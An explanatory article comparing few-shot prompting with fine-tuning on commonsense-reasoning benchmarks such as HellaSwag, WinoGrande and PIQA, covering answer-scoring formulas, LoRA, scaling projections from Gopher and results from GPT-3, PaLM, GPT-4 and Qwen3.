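# Why few-shot prompting lags behind fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning

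## Prompting, fine-tuning and tests of common sense

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which often number in the billions, until its predictions fit a very large body of text well. There are then two ways to use the pretrained model for a particular task. Prompting means describing the task in the model's input, perhaps with a few solved examples, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning means training the weights further on solved examples of the task.

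Commonsense reasoning means answering questions that depend on everyday knowledge the text does not state. Fine-tuned models have usually scored higher than prompted ones on tests of it, sometimes even when the fine-tuned models were far smaller. The same has usually been true for procedural reasoning, the part of common sense that covers which steps a practical task needs, in what order, and with what effects.

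### One question under both methods

*Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) illustrates WinoGrande, a test of common sense, with this sentence: "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so ___ always got the easier cases." Grammar allows either "Sarah" or "Maria" in the blank. A reader picks Maria because hospitals tend to give the hard cases to the better surgeon, a fact the sentence leaves out.

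In zero-shot prompting, the model receives this sentence without any solved examples, sometimes with an instruction such as "fill in the blank". In few-shot prompting, solved examples come first. The prompt might start with a completed sentence about a trophy that would not fit in a suitcase because the trophy was too large, followed by a dozen more completed sentences and then the one about the surgeons. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized this method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters. They drew the examples at random from each test's training set and typically used 10 to 100, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once.

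Few-shot prompting is also called in-context learning, though researchers disagree about how much learning takes place. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from pretraining. A recent textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), leans towards the second view and describes the method as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. In either case, the examples don't change the model's weights, so their effect doesn't carry over to the next prompt.

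Fine-tuning leaves a lasting change. For each solved example, the training program computes the probability that the model gives to the right output and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises it. Over a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of examples, each with an input $x$ and a right output $y$, training looks for the weights $\Phi$ that achieve

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

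where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the output and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Afterwards the model receives the test sentence alone, without examples, because whatever it took from them is now in the weights. General training in following instructions, which every chat assistant has had, is a different matter: putting the surgeon sentence to such an assistant is still prompting, so long as nobody has trained it on this task in particular.

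The experimenter chooses what to use as $x$ and $y$. Sood and Savelka tried three arrangements. In the first, the input lists both names with letters and the output is the letter "B". In the second, the input is the sentence up to the blank and the output is "Maria" with the words that follow it, so the model never trains on the wrong version. The third, which they preferred, doesn't use next-token prediction. They fill the blank both ways, take the vector of internal activations $h_k$ that the model computes at the end of each completed sentence, and convert it to a single score $z_k = w^{\top}h_k$, where $w$ is a small new set of weights called a classification head. Training then pushes the score of the Maria sentence above that of the Sarah sentence.

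Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and many experiments use a cheaper form of fine-tuning called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adding to it the product of two thin matrices, which are all that training touches:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}, \quad r \ll \min(d,k).$$

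$B$ starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning because the rank $r$ is small. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. At $r = 16$, the value Sood and Savelka used, $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072, less than one percent of that. LoRA still seems to perform about as well as full fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues trained 0.8 million parameters of the model RoBERTa-large with LoRA and got an average score of 89.0, against 88.9 from training all 355 million. Results from LoRA can therefore be treated as results for fine-tuning, at least on tasks of this sort.

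### The tests

Five multiple-choice tests supply much of the evidence on everyday knowledge.

- HellaSwag gives the start of a scene and asks which ending comes next. In one item a woman has a bucket and a dog that keeps dodging its bath; in the right ending she wets the dog and it runs off again. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took the scenes from video captions and from the how-to site WikiHow, and used a language model to write the wrong endings.
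- WinoGrande asks which of two people or things fills a blank. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, collected the sentences in pairs, in which changing a word or so flips the answer. If Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, the one with less time to get ready for school is Robert, and the one with more is Samuel.
- PIQA states a practical goal and offers two solutions, often only a word or two apart. To make an outdoor pillow, in an example from Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, one should blow into a trash bag and not into a tin can.
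- Social IQa asks about motives, feelings and reactions. In Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, Alex spills food all over the floor, and the question is whether Alex will next want to taste it, mop up or run around.
- CommonsenseQA asks short questions built on ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts. One of the questions in Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, is where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The choices are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain.

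| Test | Options | Score by chance | Human score | Questions in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 95.6% | about 70,000 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 94.0% | 43,972 |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 94.9% | about 21,000 |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% | 37,588 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 88.9% | 12,247 |

The chance column matters when reading a score, because 60% accuracy is ten points better than guessing on WinoGrande and forty points better on CommonsenseQA. The human figures for HellaSwag and PIQA come from majority votes, so they reflect the accuracy of a small group rather than a typical person. These two tests also come closest to procedural reasoning, since both draw on instructions for practical tasks. For several of the tests, the designers filtered out questions that a simple classifier could answer from surface patterns, though some flaws remained.

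Most of the questions in each test are for training, and papers report accuracy on a much smaller part. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study that paraphrased WinoGrande's validation sentences, points out that researchers commonly report results on those 1,267 questions because the answers to the final test questions are not public. With that many questions, an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

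### From probabilities to an answer

A next-token predictor assigns probabilities to tokens, so evaluators need a method for turning those probabilities into a choice among the answer options. Two methods are common.

Candidate scoring, which some papers call the cloze formulation, picks the option whose text the model finds most probable. For the surgeon sentence the experimenter fills the blank with each name in turn and compares the results. In general, if $x$ is the prompt and an option $y$ consists of $\ell$ tokens, the simplest score adds up the log-probabilities of those tokens:

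$$S_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

This is the logarithm of the probability of the whole option. Every extra token brings in another factor below one, so *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), which compares such set-ups, warns that the raw sum can favour short options. The usual remedy is to divide by length:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

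Some researchers divide by the number of characters instead. Brown and colleagues used the per-token version for most of GPT-3's multiple-choice results.

Length is only part of the trouble. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss a CommonsenseQA item about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath". A model may well favour the idea of a bath and still give that option a low score, because most of the probability goes to "bathtub", a commoner word for much the same thing that is not on the list. Their correction subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question:

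$$S_{\text{PMI}} = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}}).$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:". The score measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so an option is no longer penalized for being a rare phrase.

The three formulas can give different answers. Suppose the prompt describes Alex's spilled food and ends "Alex will now want to", and the options are "run around" and "mop up the floor". The probabilities below are invented.

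| | "run around" | "mop up the floor" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.04, 0.90, 0.50, 0.60 |
| Probability of the option | 0.0200 | 0.0108 |
| Summed log-probability | **−3.91** | −4.53 |
| Divided by number of tokens | −1.96 | **−1.13** |
| Probability without the story | 0.0100 | 0.00027 |
| Log-probability minus the option's own | 0.69 | **3.69** |

The model wrongly chooses "run around" when answers are scored by the raw sum, but either correction makes it choose the right answer, "mop up the floor", without changing its probabilities. Dividing by length helps here partly because "up" is so easy to predict after "mop", which points to a bias in the opposite direction from the raw sum's. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found that the per-token average tends to favour longer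 answers, whose later tokens can be predicted from more context.

No single scoring formula suits every test. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, prescribes the PMI score for CommonsenseQA, the sum of log-probabilities divided by the answer's length in characters for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, and the undivided sum for WinoGrande.

Letter answering avoids these formulas. The prompt lists the options, "A. Sarah" and "B. Maria", and the experimenter checks which letter the model makes more probable as the next token:

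$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A, B\}} P(k \mid x).$$

The letters are all equally short and plain, and the prompt shows all the options at once, whereas candidate scoring takes them one at a time. But this format adds a step, because the model has to choose Maria and then connect Maria with "B". *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models handle this format, calls this ability symbol binding. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), which argued for letters over candidate scoring, reports that the ability varies widely between models. A model weak in symbol binding can fail a question in this format that it would have answered correctly under candidate scoring.

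### The gap and a fair comparison

The gap is accuracy after fine-tuning minus accuracy with prompting, in percentage points. In Sood and Savelka's results, Qwen3-1.7B scored 51.4% on WinoGrande with zero-shot letter answering, barely above chance, and 77.5% after LoRA training to output the letter, a gap of 26 points. With candidate scoring, the untrained model reached 57.1%, which reduces the gap to 20 points. About 6 of the 26 points therefore depended on how the prompted model had to answer.

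To isolate the effect of training, a comparison of few-shot prompting and fine-tuning has to use the same model for both, since two models also differ in size and pretraining data. The model should also answer in the same way under both methods, or at least in the way that suits each method best. Ideally, the examples are the same too, so that the same 32 solved questions, for instance, are used in the prompt and for fine-tuning.

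Giving both methods the same number of examples is awkward because fine-tuning can use all of WinoGrande's roughly 40,000 training sentences, while GPT-3's prompt could hold no more than about a hundred. A comparison with equal examples shows which method gets more out of the same data. Someone choosing a method for practical use may care more about how well each performs with as many examples as it can use, and the two comparisons may favor different methods. Sood and Savelka's figures match the model and, in the 26-point comparison, the way of answering, but their prompts contained no examples.

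Many published comparisons vary all three. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 but compared its few-shot scores with the best published results from other models, which were mostly fine-tuned. Fine-tuned models of that period had often trained on tens of thousands of questions and, like those Bisk and colleagues tested on PIQA, answered through an added classification layer. GPT-3 had a few dozen examples in its prompt and answered by the probability of each option's text. More recently, Sood and Savelka also compared their tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model with published scores for GPT-3, which is about a hundred times larger. These comparisons show which system scored higher, but not how much of the difference came from training the weights.

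## How far prompted models trailed tuned ones on everyday-knowledge tests

In 2020, fine-tuned models held most of the records on commonsense tests, so Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's results with those records. They tested GPT-3 with zero, one, and several solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | No examples | One example | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned model at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
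| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 (ALUM) | 6.3 |
| WinoGrande | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 (T5) | 6.9 |
| PIQA | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 79.4 (RoBERTa) | −3.4 |

GPT-3 trailed the best fine-tuned models by six or seven points on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a modest gap for a model not tuned on either test. But RoBERTa-large, with only 355 million parameters, scored 79% on WinoGrande after fine-tuning, slightly more than GPT-3, which has about 500 times as many parameters. GPT-3 did beat some weaker fine-tuned models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 75.4% on HellaSwag.

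The solved examples made almost no difference on HellaSwag, where GPT-3 did nearly as well without them. On WinoGrande they were worth 7.5 points.

Prompted GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned record on PIQA, but the win is less impressive than it looks. The test was only months old, so researchers had had little time to raise that record. Brown and colleagues also marked the score with an asterisk because their check for overlap between the tests and GPT-3's pretraining text had flagged PIQA.

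### UNICORN raises the tuned record

Prompting's lead on PIQA lasted less than a year. Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, started from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model that learned in pretraining to restore missing stretches of text. They first trained it on six multiple-choice datasets together: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, Social IQa and two tests about everyday stories. Then they trained it further on one test at a time. (For WinoGrande, they left that test out of the first stage.)

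The resulting model, UNICORN, scored 93.9% on HellaSwag, 86.6% on WinoGrande, 90.1% on PIQA and 83.2% on Social IQa. It also reached 79.3% on CommonsenseQA, which was not one of the six. GPT-3's few-shot scores now trailed the best tuned model by 14.6 points on HellaSwag, 8.9 on WinoGrande and 7.3 on PIQA.

The mixture of six datasets probably explains only a little of this. Lourie and colleagues used a smaller T5, with 770 million parameters, to compare training on one dataset alone with training on the other five first. The extra datasets added 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 1.7 on WinoGrande, 1.7 on Social IQa and 2.0 on PIQA. Model size mattered more, as HellaSwag accuracy rose from 83.0% at 770 million parameters to 93.9% at 11 billion with much the same recipe.

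After training on HellaSwag alone, the smaller T5 scored 82.8%, above GPT-3's 79.3%. After training on WinoGrande alone, it scored 77.0%, within a point of GPT-3. On these two tests, the fine-tuned model therefore did about as well as a prompted model 200 times larger. After training on PIQA alone, it scored 80.2%, below GPT-3.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make up for a model's small size, however. *Task Compass* (2022) reports results for an even smaller T5, with 220 million parameters. After fine-tuning, it scored 56.6% on HellaSwag, 62.4% on WinoGrande and 67.7% on PIQA, all well below GPT-3's prompted scores.

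### Gopher at six sizes

If prompted models kept improving with size, they might eventually match the tuned ones without any task training. Li and colleagues tested this at DeepMind with Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models, the smallest with 44 million. All six were pretrained on the same data, so the researchers could attribute differences in accuracy to size.

"A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models" measured only what its six models had learned in pretraining. It left them untuned because a fine-tuned model's score also reflects what it learned from the test's training set. It used UNICORN as the fine-tuned model for comparison. Gopher's developers had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the tests from the pretraining data.

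The questions came from the validation sets: 10,042 for HellaSwag, 1,267 for WinoGrande, 1,954 for Social IQa and 1,838 for PIQA. Li and colleagues used candidate scoring with the per-token average. For Social IQa, they first turned each question into the start of a statement, which a text predictor can complete more naturally. For example, "How would you describe Tracy?" became "Tracy is".

Their most useful addition was an answer-only baseline, the score a model gets when given the answer options but not the question. In one Social IQa item, Tracy pays for a class trip, and the options describe her as giving, selfish or very generous. For the baseline, the experimenter leaves out the text about the trip, computes the same per-token average for each option alone, and picks the option with the highest average. If right and wrong answers are equally plausible out of context, this method should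 do no better than guessing.

The table gives three accuracies for each model and test: answer-only, then with the question but no solved examples, then with 64 solved examples.

| Parameters | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Social IQa | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8 / 28.0 / 27.9 | 48.5 / 51.3 / 50.6 | 35.5 / 42.0 / 40.9 | 60.2 / 62.6 / 61.3 |
| 117 million | 29.2 / 33.5 / 33.5 | 50.8 / 52.0 / 50.8 | 36.1 / 43.7 / 42.2 | 62.1 / 65.5 / 65.3 |
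| 417 million | 35.6 / 44.1 / 43.3 | 49.9 / 52.2 / 52.5 | 36.0 / 45.6 / 45.3 | 65.9 / 70.9 / 70.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2 / 56.7 / 56.5 | 49.7 / 58.1 / 57.3 | 35.8 / 46.9 / 50.5 | 68.4 / 74.4 / 74.6 |
| 7.1 billion | 50.4 / 69.5 / 67.9 | 52.4 / 64.6 / 62.0 | 36.9 / 48.1 / 54.2 | 70.0 / 77.4 / 78.1 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 57.0 / 79.1 / 79.3 | 50.8 / 71.1 / 74.6 | 36.3 / 50.2 / 57.5 | 73.2 / 80.5 / 81.5 |

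The answer-only scores stay close to chance at every model size on WinoGrande and Social IQa, but not on HellaSwag and PIQA. Gopher picked the right HellaSwag ending 57% of the time without the scene, compared with 25% for guessing, and the right PIQA solution 73% of the time without the goal.

Between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, PIQA accuracy without examples rose by 3.1 points, but the answer-only score rose by 3.2. Larger models were better at telling which solution sounded right, but knowing the goal helped them no more than it helped smaller ones. Li and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the difference between the two scores. For Gopher, it was 22.1 points on HellaSwag, 20.3 on WinoGrande, 13.9 on Social IQa and only 7.3 on PIQA.

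Treating a high answer-only score as a sign of surface cues in the test may be too harsh. Advice to cut paper with a spoon is bad whatever the goal, so a model that gives it a low probability without seeing the goal may be drawing on knowledge of spoons. The answer-only baseline can't distinguish the use of such knowledge from the use of wording that happens to mark the right answers.

The solved examples gave Gopher limited help. Li and colleagues drew them at random from each training set, repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times with different draws, and found that the draw made little difference. Compared with zero-shot prompting, a single example lowered accuracy by one or two points on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, and left Social IQa unchanged. With 64 examples, accuracy rose by 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 1.0 on PIQA, 3.5 on WinoGrande and 7.3 on Social IQa.

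Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain on Social IQa to its less natural wording. Of the four tests, Social IQa had the answers that were hardest for Gopher to predict as text, so a few examples showed the model what sort of phrase to expect. If they are right, the examples mostly taught the format. The smaller models mostly couldn't use the examples. On WinoGrande, 64 examples lowered the 7.1-billion-parameter model's score by 2.6 points, and on Social IQa only models with at least 1.4 billion parameters benefited.

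Even with 64 examples, Gopher trailed UNICORN by 8.6 points on PIQA, 12.0 on WinoGrande, 14.6 on HellaSwag and 25.7 on Social IQa. The scoring method can change such results considerably, but Li and colleagues mostly used the formula that gave the highest accuracy. Gopher has 60% more parameters than GPT-3, yet its few-shot scores were the same on HellaSwag and lower on WinoGrande and PIQA.

### A projection to human level

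Li and colleagues then estimated how large a prompted model would have to be to match people. They fitted a straight line to zero-shot accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters $N$,

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx a + b \log_{10} N,$$

and solved for the size at which the line reaches human accuracy $h$:

$$N^{*} = 10^{(h-a)/b}.$$

For HellaSwag, the line rises by about 14 points with each tenfold increase in size. It reaches the human level, which Li and colleagues set at 95%, at 1.4 trillion parameters, five times the size of Gopher. The slopes on the other tests are much shallower, and because each equal gain in accuracy takes another tenfold increase in size, the estimates are far larger. PIQA accuracy rose by about 5 points per tenfold increase, which put the estimate at 102 trillion parameters. WinoGrande accuracy rose by about 6 points but started lower, so the estimate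 was more than 2,000 trillion. On Social IQa, accuracy rose by only 8 points across the whole range of sizes, and the estimate was above $10^{18}$. Li and colleagues concluded that ever-larger models might not reach human performance in the near future. They suggested explicit training in common sense, or learning from images and physical interaction, as better routes.

The projection had weaknesses visible in its own data. At 280 billion parameters, the HellaSwag line predicts about 85%, but Gopher scored 79.1%, so the curve was already flattening. The Social IQa estimate ignored the scores with solved examples, and a line through the 64-example scores would have risen more than twice as fast. Most importantly, the six models differed only in size, so the fit could not predict how a model of the same size would score with more or better training.

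### What PaLM did to the projection

A first check came in 2022 with Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists its zero-shot scores. The paper's table appears to swap the rows for WinoGrande and the older, easier Winograd test, and the WinoGrande figures below assume this.

| Test | Accuracy the line predicts at 540 billion parameters | PaLM, no examples |
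|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | about 89 | 83.4 |
| PIQA | about 84 | 82.3 |
| WinoGrande | about 73 | 81.1 |

PaLM scored below Li and colleagues' trend line for score against model size on HellaSwag and PIQA, but far above it on WinoGrande. According to that line, a model would need about 13 trillion parameters to reach PaLM's WinoGrande score of 81.1%.

A smaller version of PaLM shows even more clearly that scores depended on more than parameter count. *PaLM-E* (2023), which describes a version of PaLM that also processes images, reports that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 79.7% on HellaSwag, 76.8% on WinoGrande and 80.9% on PIQA when given one solved example. Gopher, with more than four times as many parameters, scored 77.8%, 69.2% and 79.3%, also with one example.

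Part of the difference comes from how long a model trains. Tay and colleagues tested the 540-billion-parameter PaLM at three points during its pretraining. After 182 billion tokens it scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, the same as Gopher's zero-shot result. After 780 billion tokens it scored 83.4%. Over the same period, its accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.1% on WinoGrande and from 81.0% to 82.3% on PIQA.

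The kind of training also matters. Tay and colleagues trained the finished PaLM a little longer on text from its original training data, partly on filling in missing passages instead of only predicting what comes next. This added 0.16% to the computation and raised PIQA accuracy by 1.8 points, to 84.1%. On Li and colleagues' trend line, the same gain would have required a model more than twice as large.

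With one example in the prompt, PaLM scored 83.6% on HellaSwag, 83.7% on WinoGrande and 83.9% on PIQA. It trailed UNICORN, a much smaller fine-tuned model, by 10.3, 2.9 and 6.2 points respectively.

### GPT-4 and the records it had to beat

Fine-tuned models had been improving too. *ST-MoE* (2022) describes a Google model with 269 billion parameters. The model uses only a fraction of them for each token, so running it takes about as much computation as running an ordinary model with 32 billion. After fine-tuning, it scored 96.1% on WinoGrande's validation questions, above the human score of 94.0%.

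CompassMTL, a far smaller model with 567 million parameters, did nearly as well elsewhere. *Task Compass* introduced it as a version of DeBERTa, which reads a whole text at once instead of predicting it from left to right. It was trained on 14 related datasets and then on each target test, scoring each answer option together with its question. It reached 96.1% on HellaSwag, 90.5% on WinoGrande, 88.3% on PIQA and 82.2% on Social IQa. Training on HellaSwag alone gave 95.1% on that test. On HellaSwag's hidden test questions, a combination of three such models scored 95.94%, just above the human score of 95.60%.

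GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag with 10 solved examples and 87.5% on WinoGrande with 5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). These scores are for the base model, before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant, and it answered each question by giving the letter of an option. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 85.5% and 81.6%. The HellaSwag score therefore rose about ten points in one generation, reaching the 95% that Li and colleagues had used as the human level. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so its score doesn't show whether Li and colleagues' figure of 1.4 trillion parameters was too high or too low.

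OpenAI's report states that GPT-4 beat the best systems with test-specific training on every test in its comparison except DROP, a reading test. For the two commonsense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, this claim depends on an incomplete list of competing systems. The report lists ALUM's 85.6% as the HellaSwag record, the same score GPT-3 was compared against three years earlier. For WinoGrande, it lists PaLM's score with five examples, 85.1%, and omits ST-MoE's 96.1%, although it cites ST-MoE for a different test in the same table.

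Prompted GPT-4 beat the fine-tuned model UNICORN by 1.4 points on HellaSwag and 0.9 on WinoGrande. It nearly tied CompassMTL, another fine-tuned model, on HellaSwag, trailing by 0.8 points. On WinoGrande, it trailed the fine-tuned ST-MoE by 8.6 points, several times the margin of error, and CompassMTL by 3 points.

Prompting drew close in another way on CommonsenseQA, which OpenAI's report doesn't cover. In *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT randomly chosen solved examples and got 74.8%, against 79.2% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. They then improved the prompting step by step. Choosing examples similar in meaning to the question didn't help (74.7%), but choosing them by similarity in a fine-tuned model's representations raised accuracy to 76.6%. Taking a vote over several answers, each prompted with different examples, raised it to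 78.0%, and adding written reasoning followed by a check of the answer raised it to 79.0%.

ChatGPT nearly closed the gap with fine-tuned models when a model fine-tuned on the full training set picked its examples. The selection passed on some of what that model had learned, so the result depended partly on fine-tuning.

The highest scores from these studies give the following picture up to 2023.

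| Test | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.3 (GPT-4, 2023) | 96.1 (CompassMTL, 2022) | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 87.5 (GPT-4, 2023) | 96.1 (ST-MoE, 2022) | 8.6 |
| PIQA | 84.9 (PaLM-E, 2023) | 90.1 (UNICORN, 2021) | 5.2 |
| Social IQa | 57.5 (Gopher, 2021) | 83.2 (UNICORN, 2021) | 25.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0 (ChatGPT, 2023) | 79.3 (UNICORN, 2021) | 0.3 |

Prompting beat the best fine-tuned score of its day only once, with GPT-3 on PIQA in 2020. The large gap on Social IQa is mostly of historical interest, since the prompted score comes from a model that is now five years old.

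### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The best small models now match Gopher's zero-shot scores with a small fraction of its parameters. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model family, compares base models including Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 4 12B, most of which have between 4 and 12 billion parameters. With identical prompts and scoring, they reach about 76% to 82% on PIQA and 61% to 71% on WinoGrande. Li and colleagues' lines predict about 76% and 63% for a model with 8 billion parameters, so most of the newer models do better than their size would suggest. Better data and longer training are the likely reasons, though some developers may also have trained on benchmark data before release.

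The new base models still trail the tuned ones. A WinoGrande score of 71% is 8 points below what the much smaller RoBERTa-large had achieved with fine-tuning by 2020. On PIQA, the best new base model is about 8 points behind the fine-tuned UNICORN.

HellaSwag can no longer show much of a gap between prompted and tuned versions of the largest models. Both score about as well as people do, and the last few points may reflect flawed questions as much as missing knowledge. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the leading models score close to its apparent ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably. They found signs of saturation in 29 of the 60 language tests they examined, and more often in older ones. Keeping the test answers private did little to prevent saturation.

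Researchers have responded with new questions. *Global PIQA* (2025), for example, extends PIQA to more than 100 languages, and its creators have tested 146 models on it, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. WinoGrande left more room for improvement than HellaSwag, but its 8.6-point gap is based on a GPT-4 score from March 2023. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, and one may well have closed the gap.

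## The gap within one model as it grows

GPT-4 differed from the fine-tuned models it nearly matched in design and pretraining as well as size, so comparing their scores can't show whether size alone narrows the gap. A better test is to take one family of models at several sizes and compare each model's prompted score with its fine-tuned score. Sood and Savelka did this in July 2026 with Qwen3, Alibaba's openly available family of models.

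### Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Sood and Savelka trained a separate set of LoRA matrices for each test and each model size. They trained for two epochs on about 40,000 questions each for HellaSwag and WinoGrande and 16,000 for PIQA, with the same settings at every size. Before training, they tested the models zero-shot with both letter answering and candidate scoring, and the table shows the higher of the two scores. The fine-tuned scores come from the classification head, which scores each option separately.

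| Test | Parameters | Best zero-shot score | Fine-tuned score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.6 billion | 36.3 | 81.0 | 44.7 |
| | 1.7 billion | 59.4 | 90.8 | 31.4 |
| | 8 billion | 80.1 | 95.6 | 15.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.6 billion | 56.0 | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| | 1.7 billion | 57.1 | 78.2 | 21.1 |
| | 8 billion | 65.4 | 89.5 | 24.1 |
| PIQA | 0.6 billion | 67.4 | 77.8 | 10.4 |
| | 1.7 billion | 72.5 | 85.0 | 12.6 |
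| | 8 billion | 86.5 | 91.2 | 4.7 |

As the model grows, the gap shrinks by about two thirds on HellaSwag, grows by more than half on WinoGrande, and rises slightly before falling on PIQA. Larger models did better under both methods on all three tests, so whether the gap shrinks or grows depends on which score rises faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the zero-shot score on HellaSwag rose by 44 points and the tuned score by 15. On WinoGrande, the increases were 9 and 19 points. Sood and Savelka also tuned a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 94.2% on HellaSwag, 87.2% on WinoGrande and 89.7% on PIQA, but they give no zero-shot scores for it.

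Some of the smaller changes in the gap may be noise. Sood and Savelka used 1,767 questions for WinoGrande and 1,838 for PIQA, so a change of two or three points is within sampling error. The rise on PIQA between the two smaller models and the rise on WinoGrande between the two larger ones are both that small. The overall rise on WinoGrande, from 14.8 to 24.1 points, is too large to be sampling error.

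The choice of zero-shot method also affects the pattern. On PIQA, candidate scoring worked better for the two smaller models and letter answering for the largest. If the models answer by letter both before and after training, the PIQA gap falls from 23.2 to 11.0 to 5.6 points as the models get larger. The gap still shrinks on HellaSwag (52.9, 29.9 and 15.4 points) and still grows on WinoGrande (18.2, 26.1 and 28.2 points).

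The smallest model's HellaSwag gap is probably overstated with either scoring method. The model scored at chance when answering by letter. It scored higher, 36.3%, with candidate scoring, but apparently without a correction for length. When Sood and Savelka applied candidate scoring to the same model after letter training, dividing each candidate's score by its number of characters raised accuracy from 36.4% to 47.9%. A similar gain before training would reduce the gap to roughly 33 points, close to that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The evidence for a narrowing gap on HellaSwag therefore comes mainly from the step up to 8 billion parameters.

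Sood and Savelka included two tests of school science, SciQ and ARC-Challenge, which depend more on memorized facts. On SciQ, the gap fell from 23.1 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.8 at 8 billion, and on ARC-Challenge it fell from 31.9 to 1.0. By contrast, *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (2025) reports that on semantic role labelling, which involves marking who did what to whom in a sentence, untuned models with 72 billion parameters still did worse than a tuned model with 1.5 billion. How far size can replace tuning evidently depends a lot on the task.

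### Points and shares of errors

A gap in percentage points has to shrink as the prompted score nears 100%, because less room remains for improvement. On HellaSwag, perfect fine-tuning could have added 63.7 points to the smallest Qwen3 model but only 19.9 to the largest. A second measure allows for this by dividing the gap by the prompted model's error rate. If $P$ is the prompted accuracy and $F$ the fine-tuned accuracy, both in percent, the share of errors that tuning removes is

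$$s = \frac{F-P}{100-P}.$$

This is a net figure, since tuning may also make some correct answers wrong. Sood and Savelka's scores give the following results.

| Test | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70% | 77% | 78% |
| WinoGrande | 34% | 49% | 70% |
| PIQA | 32% | 46% | 35% |
| SciQ | 71% | 50% | 17% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47% | 24% | 10% |

On HellaSwag, the gap in points shrank as the model grew, but the share of errors that tuning removed rose. The smallest model got about 6,400 of the 10,042 questions wrong when prompted and 1,900 wrong after tuning. The largest got about 2,000 wrong when prompted and 440 after tuning. Rearranging the formula as $F-P = s\,(100-P)$ shows why the gap can shrink even when $s$ doesn't. Training that always halved the errors would add 30 points to a model scoring 40%, but only 5 to one scoring 90%.

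The gap in points matters most to someone deciding whether tuning is worth the effort, because it shows how many more questions the tuned model gets right. The share of errors that tuning removes is a better measure of whether a larger model has less to gain from training. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, this share gives no sign that larger models have less to gain. On the science tests, both measures fall as the model grows, so prompting did catch up there.

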